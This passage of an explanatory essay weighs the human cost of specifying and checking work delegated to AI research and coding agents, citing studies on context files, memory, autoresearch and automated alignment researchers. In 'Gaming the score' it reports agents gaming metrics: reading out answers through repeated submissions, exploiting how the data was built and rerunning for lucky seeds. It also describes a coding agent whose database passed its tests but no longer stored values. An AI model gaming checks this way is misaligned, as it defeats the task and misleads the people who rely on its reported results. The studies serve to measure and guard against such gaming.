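| Case | Net minutes saved per task | Tasks to pay back three hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always follows the file | 5 | 36 |
| Updating the file takes 20 minutes every 20 tasks | 4 | 45 |
| The agent follows the file on 60% of tasks | 3 | 60 |
| An outdated rule wastes 40 minutes on 1 task in 20 | 3 | 60 |
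| An outdated rule wastes 40 minutes on 1 task in 8 | 0 | Never |

Experiments on real repositories have found that these context files do little to raise success rates. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested several models and coding agents with files written by developers and by language models. Neither kind generally raised the share of tasks the agents completed, and the files increased the cost of running the models by over 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a larger study of Claude agents that found no significant effect on correctness.

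Gloaguen also found that agents followed the instructions in the files well, but that overviews of the repository did not help them, probably because an agent can learn the layout by looking at the repository. If so, people can stop writing overviews. Gloaguen concluded that the files are useful for specifying non-standard practices, which an agent would have trouble guessing. A rule about five seeds is one example. Such a rule might not change a measured success rate, because a script that trains with one seed can still pass its tests. Comparing success rates also doesn't measure whether the file saved anyone from retyping the same instructions.

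The researcher in *Two Weeks* had more trouble. They wrote a careful CLAUDE.md for each new module, including a list of things not to do, but the agent often failed to read it or soon forgot it. The researcher then had to repeat the relevant parts in the chat, which cancels some of the saving. They suspected the cause was the length of their tasks, whereas Gloaguen's agents each worked on a single issue. Better models could largely remove this problem. Writing the file also helped the researcher work out the module's details, so some of that time would have been well spent even if no agent had read it.

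Agent users are adopting standing context quickly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, supports "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of weekly Codex users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% by 11 June. Inside OpenAI the figure was 96.2%. These counts include skills that come with the product, such as image generation, which users didn't have to write. But much of the growth came from custom skills, such as a team's guidelines for plotting data.

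### Learning what one person means

An agent that remembered earlier sessions could make even the file unnecessary. Suppose a researcher asks the agent to "normalize" a feature. That can mean rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, or subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the researcher explained last month that they always mean the second, the agent should not have to ask.

In July 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*. They started from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, and rewrote the problems as ambiguous requests. The requests came from simulated users, each with two fixed habits of leaving things unclear, such as omitting context. A model received five finished sessions with a user and then a new request from the same user. It had up to eight turns to ask questions or submit code.

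Across 12 models, the earlier sessions raised the share of requests solved in the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points and the share solved within eight turns by 6.8 points. The average number of turns fell by 0.81. If each turn took four minutes of a person's time, as in the warmup example, memory would save a little over three minutes a task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, rising from 24.3% to 60.3% on the first reply. For comparison, two of the models solved about 90% of the original, unambiguous problems on the first reply.

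Xu and colleagues then varied the history for three of the models. The figures are the percentages of requests solved on the first reply.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2.3 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Five sessions with other users | 29.0 | 15.7 | 34.7 |
| Five sessions with the same user | 31.0 | 17.7 | 46.7 |
| The same user's sessions, through the memory tool mem0 | 11.7 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
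| The same user's sessions, after a relevance check | 44.3 | 18.3 | 51.3 |

GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from strangers' sessions as from the user's own, so most of its improvement didn't come from learning what one person means. It may have learned from the examples to attempt an answer before asking questions. GLM-5.2 did learn something about the individual user, gaining another 12 points from the user's own sessions. Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts from past conversations, did worse than simply showing the model the old sessions. The relevance check worked better. A language model first read the history and decided whether it settled the new ambiguity, then pointed to the most useful session or listed what was still unclear.

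The simulated users never changed their habits, but real ones do. In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, a reader who uses coding agents wrote that their preferences shift as a project evolves, and that "stale memory is worse than no memory". A better agent could point out some outdated information, such as an instruction file that names one data folder when the latest scripts use another. But if the researcher changed their mind in a conversation yesterday, the agent has no evidence of the change.

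### How practice changed

In October 2025, Karpathy found it slower to explain nanochat's code than to write it. He later told the No Priors podcast that "something flipped" in December and that he had probably not typed a line of code since. He now hands agents whole features. When an agent fails, he tends to blame himself for weak instructions in the project file or for not giving it a good enough memory tool, so he still considers standing context important. He explains less per feature but requests many more features, and the interviewer, Sarah Guo, recalled him saying that he had to "express my will to my agents for 16 hours a day".

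Jack Clark of Anthropic reported a similar change in January 2026. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, he describes asking Claude to download the archive of his newsletter and build a search tool for it. He had tried this for several years and given up whenever he hit an obstacle. Claude finished in under an hour while he wrote an essay. Everything it needed was on a public website, and the job was fairly standard.

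Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions in its staff's Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The median stretch of work between human messages in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by Latent Space. Only the longest stretches grew much. The Decoder reports that the top 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026.

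The most recent figures, from OpenAI, concern machine learning research itself. Its September report found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the new estimates OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole increase. Researchers may also have written longer first messages, as Anthropic's staff may have done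 when their number of turns fell.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher estimates that the benefit varies with the stage of a project. They describe work on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a trained network into parts that people can understand. Their team had spent most of its time testing variants of a method on toy models, looking at the results and testing again. The researcher estimates that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Agents would run several rounds of tests themselves, and people would review a selection of the results.

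Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics were less clear. More of the work was thinking about which variants made sense. The researcher stood by the first estimate for the earlier work, but thought they had generalised too far from it. The project had reached a stage where it was harder to say what a good result would look like, though the agents had not got worse. A commenter on the post agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial tasks, but doubted that these were easy to automate.

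### Choices nobody has made

An agent can infer a preference from reading, convention or memory only if the person already has one, so better inference cannot help when the person is undecided. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, every ambiguous request had a hidden reference solution, so there was always a right answer to infer. But the researcher who asks whether warmup matters may not yet know whether they want the best accuracy or a robust recipe. An agent could choose accuracy because most papers report it, and the researcher might accept the plot without noticing that a choice was made.

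A miniature run like those Petridis and colleagues suggested could help the researcher decide sooner, for example by showing where the recipes differ at two batch sizes. Scientists already use AI to develop their questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Those exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, while those working on a specific question usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The safety researcher also thought that a list of suggestions from current models might help a person see the underlying problem, even though the models were too weak to design good changes to the team's training method. Someone would still have to read the list, and a longer list takes more time to read.

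## The view that researchers should specify a measurable goal, not a method

A researcher who knows what they want can sometimes state it as a number to improve. An AI agent then tries a change, measures the result, and keeps the change only if the number improved, so nobody has to write instructions for each experiment. People who favour this approach would spend their time on the metric, the budget and a safe place to run experiments, and leave the method to the agent.

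In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Andrej Karpathy wrote that a task suits automatic optimisation only if a system can start new attempts from scratch, make many of them, and have each one scored automatically. Karpathy was writing about training neural networks, but an agent that searches for a better program needs the same conditions. Willison gives the example of Liquid, 20-year-old software that Shopify uses to generate web pages. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, gave an agent a prompt file and a script that ran Liquid's tests and measured its speed. After about 120 experiments in two days, Liquid was 53% faster on the benchmarks. As Willison points out, a benchmark script turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can act on. Liquid also already had 974 tests, so Lütke did not have to write down everything the software must keep doing.

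*Takes on automating alignment* gives a similar explanation for the results on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. Models wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, which would have taken a person several days, because they had many tests that showed whether they were making progress.

People still have to build the metric and the environment, and they recover that time over many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that the setup takes 40 hours, and that each experiment would otherwise take 12 minutes to specify and 8 to check. The researcher recovers the 40 hours after 120 experiments. But this calculation overstates the time saved if the agent's search is wasteful. If the researcher could have reached the same result with 30 well-chosen experiments, the setup took 40 hours and saved only ten, so it is worthwhile only if the researcher can use it again.

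### Autoresearch

Karpathy released a working example in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent a program that trains a small language model on one GPU and lets it experiment overnight. Three files matter:

- `program.md` contains the instructions, in plain English. The person writes and revises this file.
- `train.py` contains the model and the training code. The agent can change anything in it, including the architecture and the batch size.
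- `prepare.py` prepares the data and measures the result. The agent must leave it alone.

Every training run lasts five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour or 100 a night. The metric is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, and lower is better. Karpathy chose bytes because the usual measure, loss per token, also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. With shorter tokens, the loss per token could fall even if the model predicted the text no better.

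The person starts by asking the agent to read `program.md` and begin an experiment. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, compares the file to a brief for a graduate student. The agent should edit the training code, run it, and save the new version if the score improved or go back to the old one if it didn't. It should give up on an idea after a few failed attempts to fix a crash, and it should never stop to ask a human. Karpathy specified a procedure for running experiments, but not which experiments to run.

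Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The best time on the leaderboard of *nanochat*, Karpathy's larger training project, had been 2.02 hours, so an 11% cut would save about 13 minutes a run. If a researcher had spent five minutes specifying each experiment, writing the instructions would have taken 58 hours, and 97% of the experiments would have produced no improvement. Lütke tried the same approach on a model for Shopify's internal data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight.

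An agent that keeps every change that improves the score will keep some that improved it only by chance. The gain on the larger model suggests that Karpathy's 20 changes were not all luck. The five-minute limit makes experiments on one machine comparable, but it also means that the agent is looking for the best model after five minutes of training. A very short warmup might give the best score at that point and still be a bad choice for a run of several hours.

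Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that the older searches were far weaker, because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. An agent also needs less specification, because it can read the training code and propose its own changes, while someone setting up a conventional search has to define which settings may vary and over what range.

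Specifying a single score works better for a researcher who wants an improved model than for one who wants to know why it improved, so this approach is a poor fit for the original warmup request. The researcher could ask for the highest held-out accuracy, averaged over five seeds, within 60 GPU-hours. The agent might return a better recipe with a different warmup, learning rate and batch size, and the researcher still wouldn't know whether warmup matters. To find out, the researcher has to ask the agent to compare runs that differ only in warmup.

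### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment with a harder problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

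Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 65% by training on the teacher's answers has recovered a quarter of that gap, so it scores 0.25.

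*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. On the main dataset, the models had to predict which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated place to run code), training tools, and the researchers' versions of the earlier methods. The agents could share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a score, but they did not have the correct answers.

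After five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training. One of their unusual methods trained the strong model only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted how the model internally grouped similar texts. This method recovered 0.75.

The experiment shows that agents can make a great deal of progress on a score without anyone telling them which methods to try. It doesn't show that an agent makes more progress per hour than a person, because the two researchers had a narrower job and spent far fewer hours on it. They tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, their seven days came to 112 hours between them.

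### How much direction helped

In the main experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another consider giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents received no such suggestions, and its members soon settled on similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had, but well short of the first team's 0.97. The researchers ran only one team of each kind, so chance may account for part of the difference.

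Agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to analysing results, agents went ahead with full training runs even when an idea depended on an untested assumption. Without a fixed sequence, they first tested the assumption with an experiment that used little compute. The researchers also had agents start from a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these sounded sensible but did not work, and the agents wasted computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped. Both findings come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

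In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents did about equally well whether they started from human experts' ideas or chose their own direction. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For seven of these, 28 experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, developed 30 methods. The team started 30 runs from these methods and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, so the benefit of varied starting points in the April study may depend on the problem or the model.

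Up to a day of expert work on the method made no measurable difference to the score. But all the agents could read a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared, and it may have contained much of what the experts would have told them.

### The cost of the setup

Neither study reports how long people spent building the metric and the environment. Wen and colleagues write that they put "substantial effort" into making their datasets difficult and hard to game. They checked that a model could not do well just by remembering its training data. In the coding data, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty, so a model could not guess the answer from the difficulty alone. They also built the scoring server, the forum and the shared training tools. The seven days spent on the earlier methods were partly setup too, because the agents received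 the resulting code.

The follow-up study gives a better idea of what people have to write. For each kind of bad behaviour, the agents received a briefing with five parts:

- a definition of the behaviour;
- the scoring rule;
- a list of benchmarks, with the model's current score on each and a hint about how to improve it;
- a note that the team would also use a hidden benchmark;
- the rules, such as a ban on using benchmark data for training.

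This is a substantial specification, but one briefing served roughly 150 attempts.

Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten behaviours, the team would have read around 2,000 items, which takes 33 hours at a minute each. The total would be lower if the team checked several benchmarks from one dataset together, and higher if it rejected many candidates. At the study's rates of $150 an hour for a researcher and about $4 for an agent, 33 hours of reading would cost about as much as 1,250 agent-hours. Most of these benchmarks already existed, but a researcher with a new kind of problem would have to build them first.

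### Gaming the score

A metric can omit something important, just as written instructions can. In the April study, the score counted correct predictions. The researchers wanted the strong model to make those predictions by learning from the weak one, but the agents found several other ways to get correct predictions.

| What the agents did | Why it was not a solution |
|---|---|
| On maths problems, told the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually right | It ignored the weak teacher |
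| On coding problems, ran the code against tests to see whether it worked | Neither model had to judge the code |
| Worked out which model had written each piece of code, and which models were usually right | It exploited how the researchers had assembled the data |
| Tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next | Some of the gain was chance |
| Changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose | It revealed the correct answers |

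None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they changed the environment to block some of them, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. The team chose the chat data for the main experiment partly because it was harder to game. Anthropic reports that the researchers found and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

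Each fix rules out some methods. A researcher who wanted to specify only the goal therefore ends up specifying part of the method too, often after an agent has done something the researcher had not thought to forbid.

Chen and colleagues wrote more of these rules in advance. They prohibited training on benchmark data or on the outputs of stronger models, and had a separate model read each agent's code before the experiment ran. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the study reports as its best involved cheating, although a reviewing model can miss unfamiliar tricks.

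*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse as optimisation becomes more powerful, because almost no useful reward function is perfectly specified and a stronger search finds more of the gaps. The essay is about reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. If the same is true of agents given a written goal, better agents may need less explanation of the project but a more carefully designed metric. The low rate of cheating in the follow-up doesn't settle the question, because it used both newer agents and stricter rules.

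### Results outside the original test

A legitimate method may also work only where the agent developed it. In the April study, the researchers applied the agents' two best methods from the chat data to maths and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the human-tuned methods had achieved there. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

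The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical account it had recovered 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The researchers suspected they had not obtained good enough judgements from the larger model, and they had tried only one simple way of asking for them.

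Chen and colleagues asked the agents to improve three to five benchmarks at once to make the methods more general. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not do well by focusing on the easiest one. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. One number may therefore be enough to direct an agent in machine learning, but it may have to combine several tests that people have chosen and checked.

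The check on general abilities was fairly loose. For five of the ten behaviours, instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points on one test, and the drops passed because the test was too small to rule out chance. A researcher who would reject a ten-point drop has to say so and run a larger test.

The follow-up also had more success with a model close to production. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Both scores come from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was trying to score well on, so they may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

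### Research without a metric

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has an objective score, which most alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that this lack makes it dangerous to hand alignment research over to agents, even if they are not trying to sabotage it. The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, on which experts can reliably agree whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success. People are still good judges of some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but the paper focuses on those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

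Its main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Researchers would like to measure whether the system secretly pursues goals of its own, but they cannot safely give it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. Agents can improve the scores on these substitutes, but somebody still has to make that judgement.

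Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 30%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make such shared errors more common, because copies of one model have the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that people notice.

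In most fields, later experiments would expose the errors. A long training run that went badly would probably reveal a wrong conclusion about warmup, but a wrong conclusion that an advanced AI system is safe might be discovered only after its deployment had caused a disaster. The argument is therefore much stronger for alignment than for research on making models more capable, where Bowkis and colleagues agree that success is usually easy to measure and feedback is quick. Even in that research, someone has to choose the metric, which is the kind of formalization that Africa considers the bottleneck in alignment research.

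Anthropic replies that progress on measurable problems could help with the others. If agents discovered a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked in many domains, researchers could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how well a model plans a research project. The mixed results on coding and in production suggest that the methods found so far are not general enough. *Alignment is not solved* suggests that agents could make up for poor research judgement by trying many ideas, including ones that a good researcher would dismiss, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. Replication would catch results that were due to luck, as in the trick with random seeds, but not an assumption that every copy of the agent shared.

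Bowkis and colleagues think it would be difficult to know whether Anthropic's plan had worked. An agent trained on measurable tasks might also judge unmeasurable ones well, but researchers cannot check this directly if they have no reliable way to judge the answers. They propose testing agents on research finished after the agents' training data ends, so that people know the answers but the agents do not. Another option is to use questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot, and see whether agents help the non-experts get them right. Someone would have to prepare the questions and answers, but could reuse them for each new agent until they leaked into its training data.

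## The view that checking results costs more than describing tasks

When a task has no reliable metric, someone has to judge each result. Some researchers think that judging results, rather than writing requests, takes most of the human time in delegation. An agent can answer one line of instructions with a thousand lines of code. If the requester needs an hour to decide whether the code is right, cutting the time spent writing the request from ten minutes to one saves only about an eighth of their total time. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this will become normal in software, because human judgement and realistic testing become the scarce resources as agents make code easier to write.

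*Delegation and Verification Under AI* uses data on a clinician who read chest X-rays for 38 patients, once alone and once with an AI's findings, which required no written request. With the AI, the clinician spent 32% less time per patient. Using its formulas, the paper estimates that 91% of the remaining time went to checking the AI and the rest to redoing what it got wrong. The clinician got every finding right for 17 patients alone and for 15 with the AI; the AI alone did so for 14. The data cover only one person and the time split is an estimate, but the case shows how checking can take up most of the time even when describing the task takes none.

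### Checks written before and after the work

A researcher can do some of the checking in advance by writing down what an acceptable result looks like. This adds to the specification and shortens the review. Like an instruction file, the written description saves time only if the researcher uses it often enough.

Suppose the researcher in the warmup example spends 30 minutes writing a script that confirms each run used the right data and seeds, then compares the effect of warmup with the spread between seeds. If the script cuts the review of each result from 8 minutes to 3, the researcher recovers the 30 minutes after six results. They lose 25 minutes if they run a single test and gain 20 if they test ten datasets. A researcher who skips the script and asks only whether warmup matters has to judge from each plot whether the question has been answered.

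A check can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. A person who relies on such a test will reject good work. A check that is too loose lets bad work through, which is harder to notice.

### A model of delegating and checking

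*Delegation and Verification Under AI* treats the decision as a calculation. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and if they delegate it, they choose how carefully to check the result. The expected cost is

(1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

- d is the probability that the worker delegates the task.
- C_w is the cost of doing it by hand.
- C_a is the fixed cost of having the AI do it, which the paper usually sets to zero.
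- s is the effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 to 1, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort.
- p_a is the chance that the AI's work is correct.
- φ(s) is the chance that the worker notices an error if there is one. It rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

The last product is the expected cost of redoing the work, which happens only if the AI is wrong and the worker notices. Unlike the break-even rule, the model allows for undetected errors, so the worker has to weigh the cost against the value of a correct result.

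The paper's default values give a usable example once they are scaled so that the task takes 40 minutes by hand. The researcher gets it right 75% of the time and the agent 65%. A correct result is worth 560 minutes more to the researcher than a wrong one. Let *h* be the number of minutes of checking in which the researcher would catch half of the agent's errors, so that *t* minutes catch a share t / (t + h). Compared with working by hand, delegating then gains

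133 × t / (t + h) − t − 16 minutes

The 133 minutes is the expected gain from perfect checking, calculated as a 35% chance of an error times the 380 minutes gained on average by catching the error and redoing the work. The 16 minutes is the 56 minutes lost to the agent's lower accuracy (10% of 560) minus the 40 minutes of manual work that the researcher avoids.

A tiny difference in checking ability can change how the researcher spends nearly all of their time. If *h* is 57, they would lose slightly by delegating, however long they checked, so they do the task by hand. If *h* is 56, delegating gains 0.4 minutes, so they delegate and spend 30 minutes checking. They then catch 35% of the agent's errors, spend 35 minutes in total, and get a correct result 74% of the time.

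The switch is abrupt because every delegated task brings the same expected gain. If the gain is positive, the researcher should delegate all such tasks, and if it is negative, none. The paper finds that the change becomes gradual if delegating more carries its own rising cost, as it might for someone losing familiarity with their code.

A poor checker can switch straight from manual work to unchecked delegation. Suppose two researchers would each need 150 minutes of checking to catch half the errors, so checking isn't worth the time for either. One can do a task by hand in 55 minutes and does so. The other would need 57 minutes and delegates it without checking the result, so the chance of a correct result drops from 75% to 65%. Among people who already delegate, the best amount of checking shrinks gradually to zero as their ability falls.

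A more accurate agent can lead to less accurate results. If the agent's accuracy rises from 65% to 68%, a person who is poor at checking its work and used to do the 40-minute task by hand will delegate it unchecked, and their results will be right 68% of the time instead of 75%. To that person, the time saved is worth slightly more than the lost accuracy, but an employer who cares more about errors does not benefit.

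The model has no separate term for specification, so the simplest approach is to include it in C_a as a fixed cost of delegating. If writing a specification took twelve minutes and changed nothing else, delegating would be worthwhile for fewer researchers, only those who could catch half the errors within about 39 minutes. But people write specifications to change the other terms. The next table applies invented effects to the researcher with an *h* of 56.

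| Effect of specification | Best choice | Minutes checking | Total minutes | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | Delegate | 30 | 35 | 74% |
| 12 minutes, no effect | Work by hand | 0 | 40 | 75% |
| 12 minutes, agent's accuracy rises to 75% | Delegate | 17 | 31 | 79% |
| 12 minutes, half of errors caught in 20 minutes | Delegate | 32 | 52 | 81% |

A specification reduces checking if it makes the agent more accurate. In this example, making errors easier to find does not reduce checking, because each minute of checking catches more errors and the researcher has good reason to keep going. They catch 61% of the errors instead of 35%, but spend longer on the task than if they had done it by hand. A clear acceptance check may therefore be worth writing even if it saves no time.

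### A database that stopped storing data

The model rests on the assumption that the worker can recognize an error. Krentsel and colleagues discuss what happens when the test is wrong. In their main example, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many operations per second and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. The benchmark generated its test data from a starting number, so the agent's program kept that number and recalculated each value when it was needed.

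Krentsel and colleagues identify two separate faults. The "requirement gap" is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues concede that they would not have thought to. The "model gap" is the difference between the conditions of the test and those of real use, where nobody can recalculate a customer's address from a starting number. (The model here is a picture of the environment, not an AI model.) Testing with unpredictable values would have exposed the trick but left the written requirement incomplete, and adding the requirement alone would not have given the benchmark a way to check whether a program met it.

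Both faults could occur in the warmup test. The researcher might ask for the best accuracy when the team needs a recipe that still works when the batch size changes, which is a requirement gap. Or they might measure accuracy on last year's support tickets when customers now write about a different product, which is a model gap.

For a small closed problem, people can close both gaps. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and one line states the right answer for all of them. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in most software nobody can show that either gap is closed, because people find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the general rule, and because the world keeps changing. A mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. Lorica (2026) gives an example from mathematics in *One question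 I'd ask every team building agents*. Researchers compared an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow with the version that a proof checker had accepted, and found that part of the checked version needed a stronger assumption and so proved less. The written proof may well be correct, but someone had to read both versions to find out what the computer had verified.

People also can't hand all of the checking to more agents, because a second agent that reviews the code against the same requirements and tests is likely to miss the same omission. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes hiding the tests from the agent that writes the code and having a person approve a written "verification contract" that sets out what the tests must establish. This approval puts human effort back at the start of the task, where it is hard to distinguish from specification. Neither paper measures how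 many minutes that effort takes.

### What explicit criteria cost

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures for the effort of checking machine learning work. It tested agents on reproducing the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. It graded each attempt against a rubric for that paper, which divided a successful reproduction into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

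Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it, often over several more rounds. This took multiple weeks and "many tens of hours" of labour per paper. The authors also had to supply a list of clarifications for each paper, because even the published paper left too much about the experiments unspecified. Starace and colleagues note that other rubrics would have been equally valid, so part of the work was deciding what to give credit for.

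Even with the rubric, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. The rubric's main benefit was that it let a language model do the grading. The model agreed with human graders on about 83% of the requirements and cost $66 per attempt, against $1,200 for an expert working 12 hours at $100 an hour. At those prices, a team that spent 50 hours on a rubric would recover the cost after five attempts, assuming an expert would need the same 12 hours without one. PaperBench involved 646 attempts, so the rubrics were well worth writing. A researcher who wants to reproduce one paper once would do better to read the result than to write a rubric.

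The figure is similar for software. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark on which open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, spent more than 40 hours per task. That time includes building the task as well as defining an acceptable solution. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that the benchmark's criteria wrongly accept 81% fewer solutions than those of an earlier benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

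Starace and colleagues expect rubrics to need less detail as the models that apply them improve. A poor grader needs a criterion such as "the training code is correct" broken into twenty parts, but a good one can apply it as written. Agents might also write the criteria. The models of early 2025 could not produce a reliable rubric on their own. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related job, writing practice tasks for training other models.

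Each task needed instructions, a working environment and a program to verify the answer. The agent received an existing task and records of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempting it six times. It then had 45 minutes to write a new task that tested the same weaknesses. The new task was usable if it had none of eight defects, such as a verifier that never checks whether the answer is right, and if DeepSeek solved it one to four times in six attempts. The score also depended on how many of the weaknesses the task tested.

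None of the five agents scored above 0.20 out of 1. Each produced between 5 and 10 usable tasks in 48 attempts. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 and took between 202 and 410 minutes, depending on the agent. When the time allowed per attempt increased from 45 to 180 minutes, the best agent, Kimi K3, raised its score from 0.18 to 0.54. It produced about three times as many usable tasks at almost the same cost per task ($12.62 instead of $11.88).

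The agents mostly failed to judge difficulty. Between 75% and 85% of their tasks were too easy or too hard for DeepSeek. For four of the five agents, nearly all the remaining tasks passed the check for defects, although another language model did the checking. An agent cannot work out how often a model will solve a task just by thinking about it. It has to run the model, look at the result and adjust the task, and the longer time limit gave Kimi K3 time to do this.

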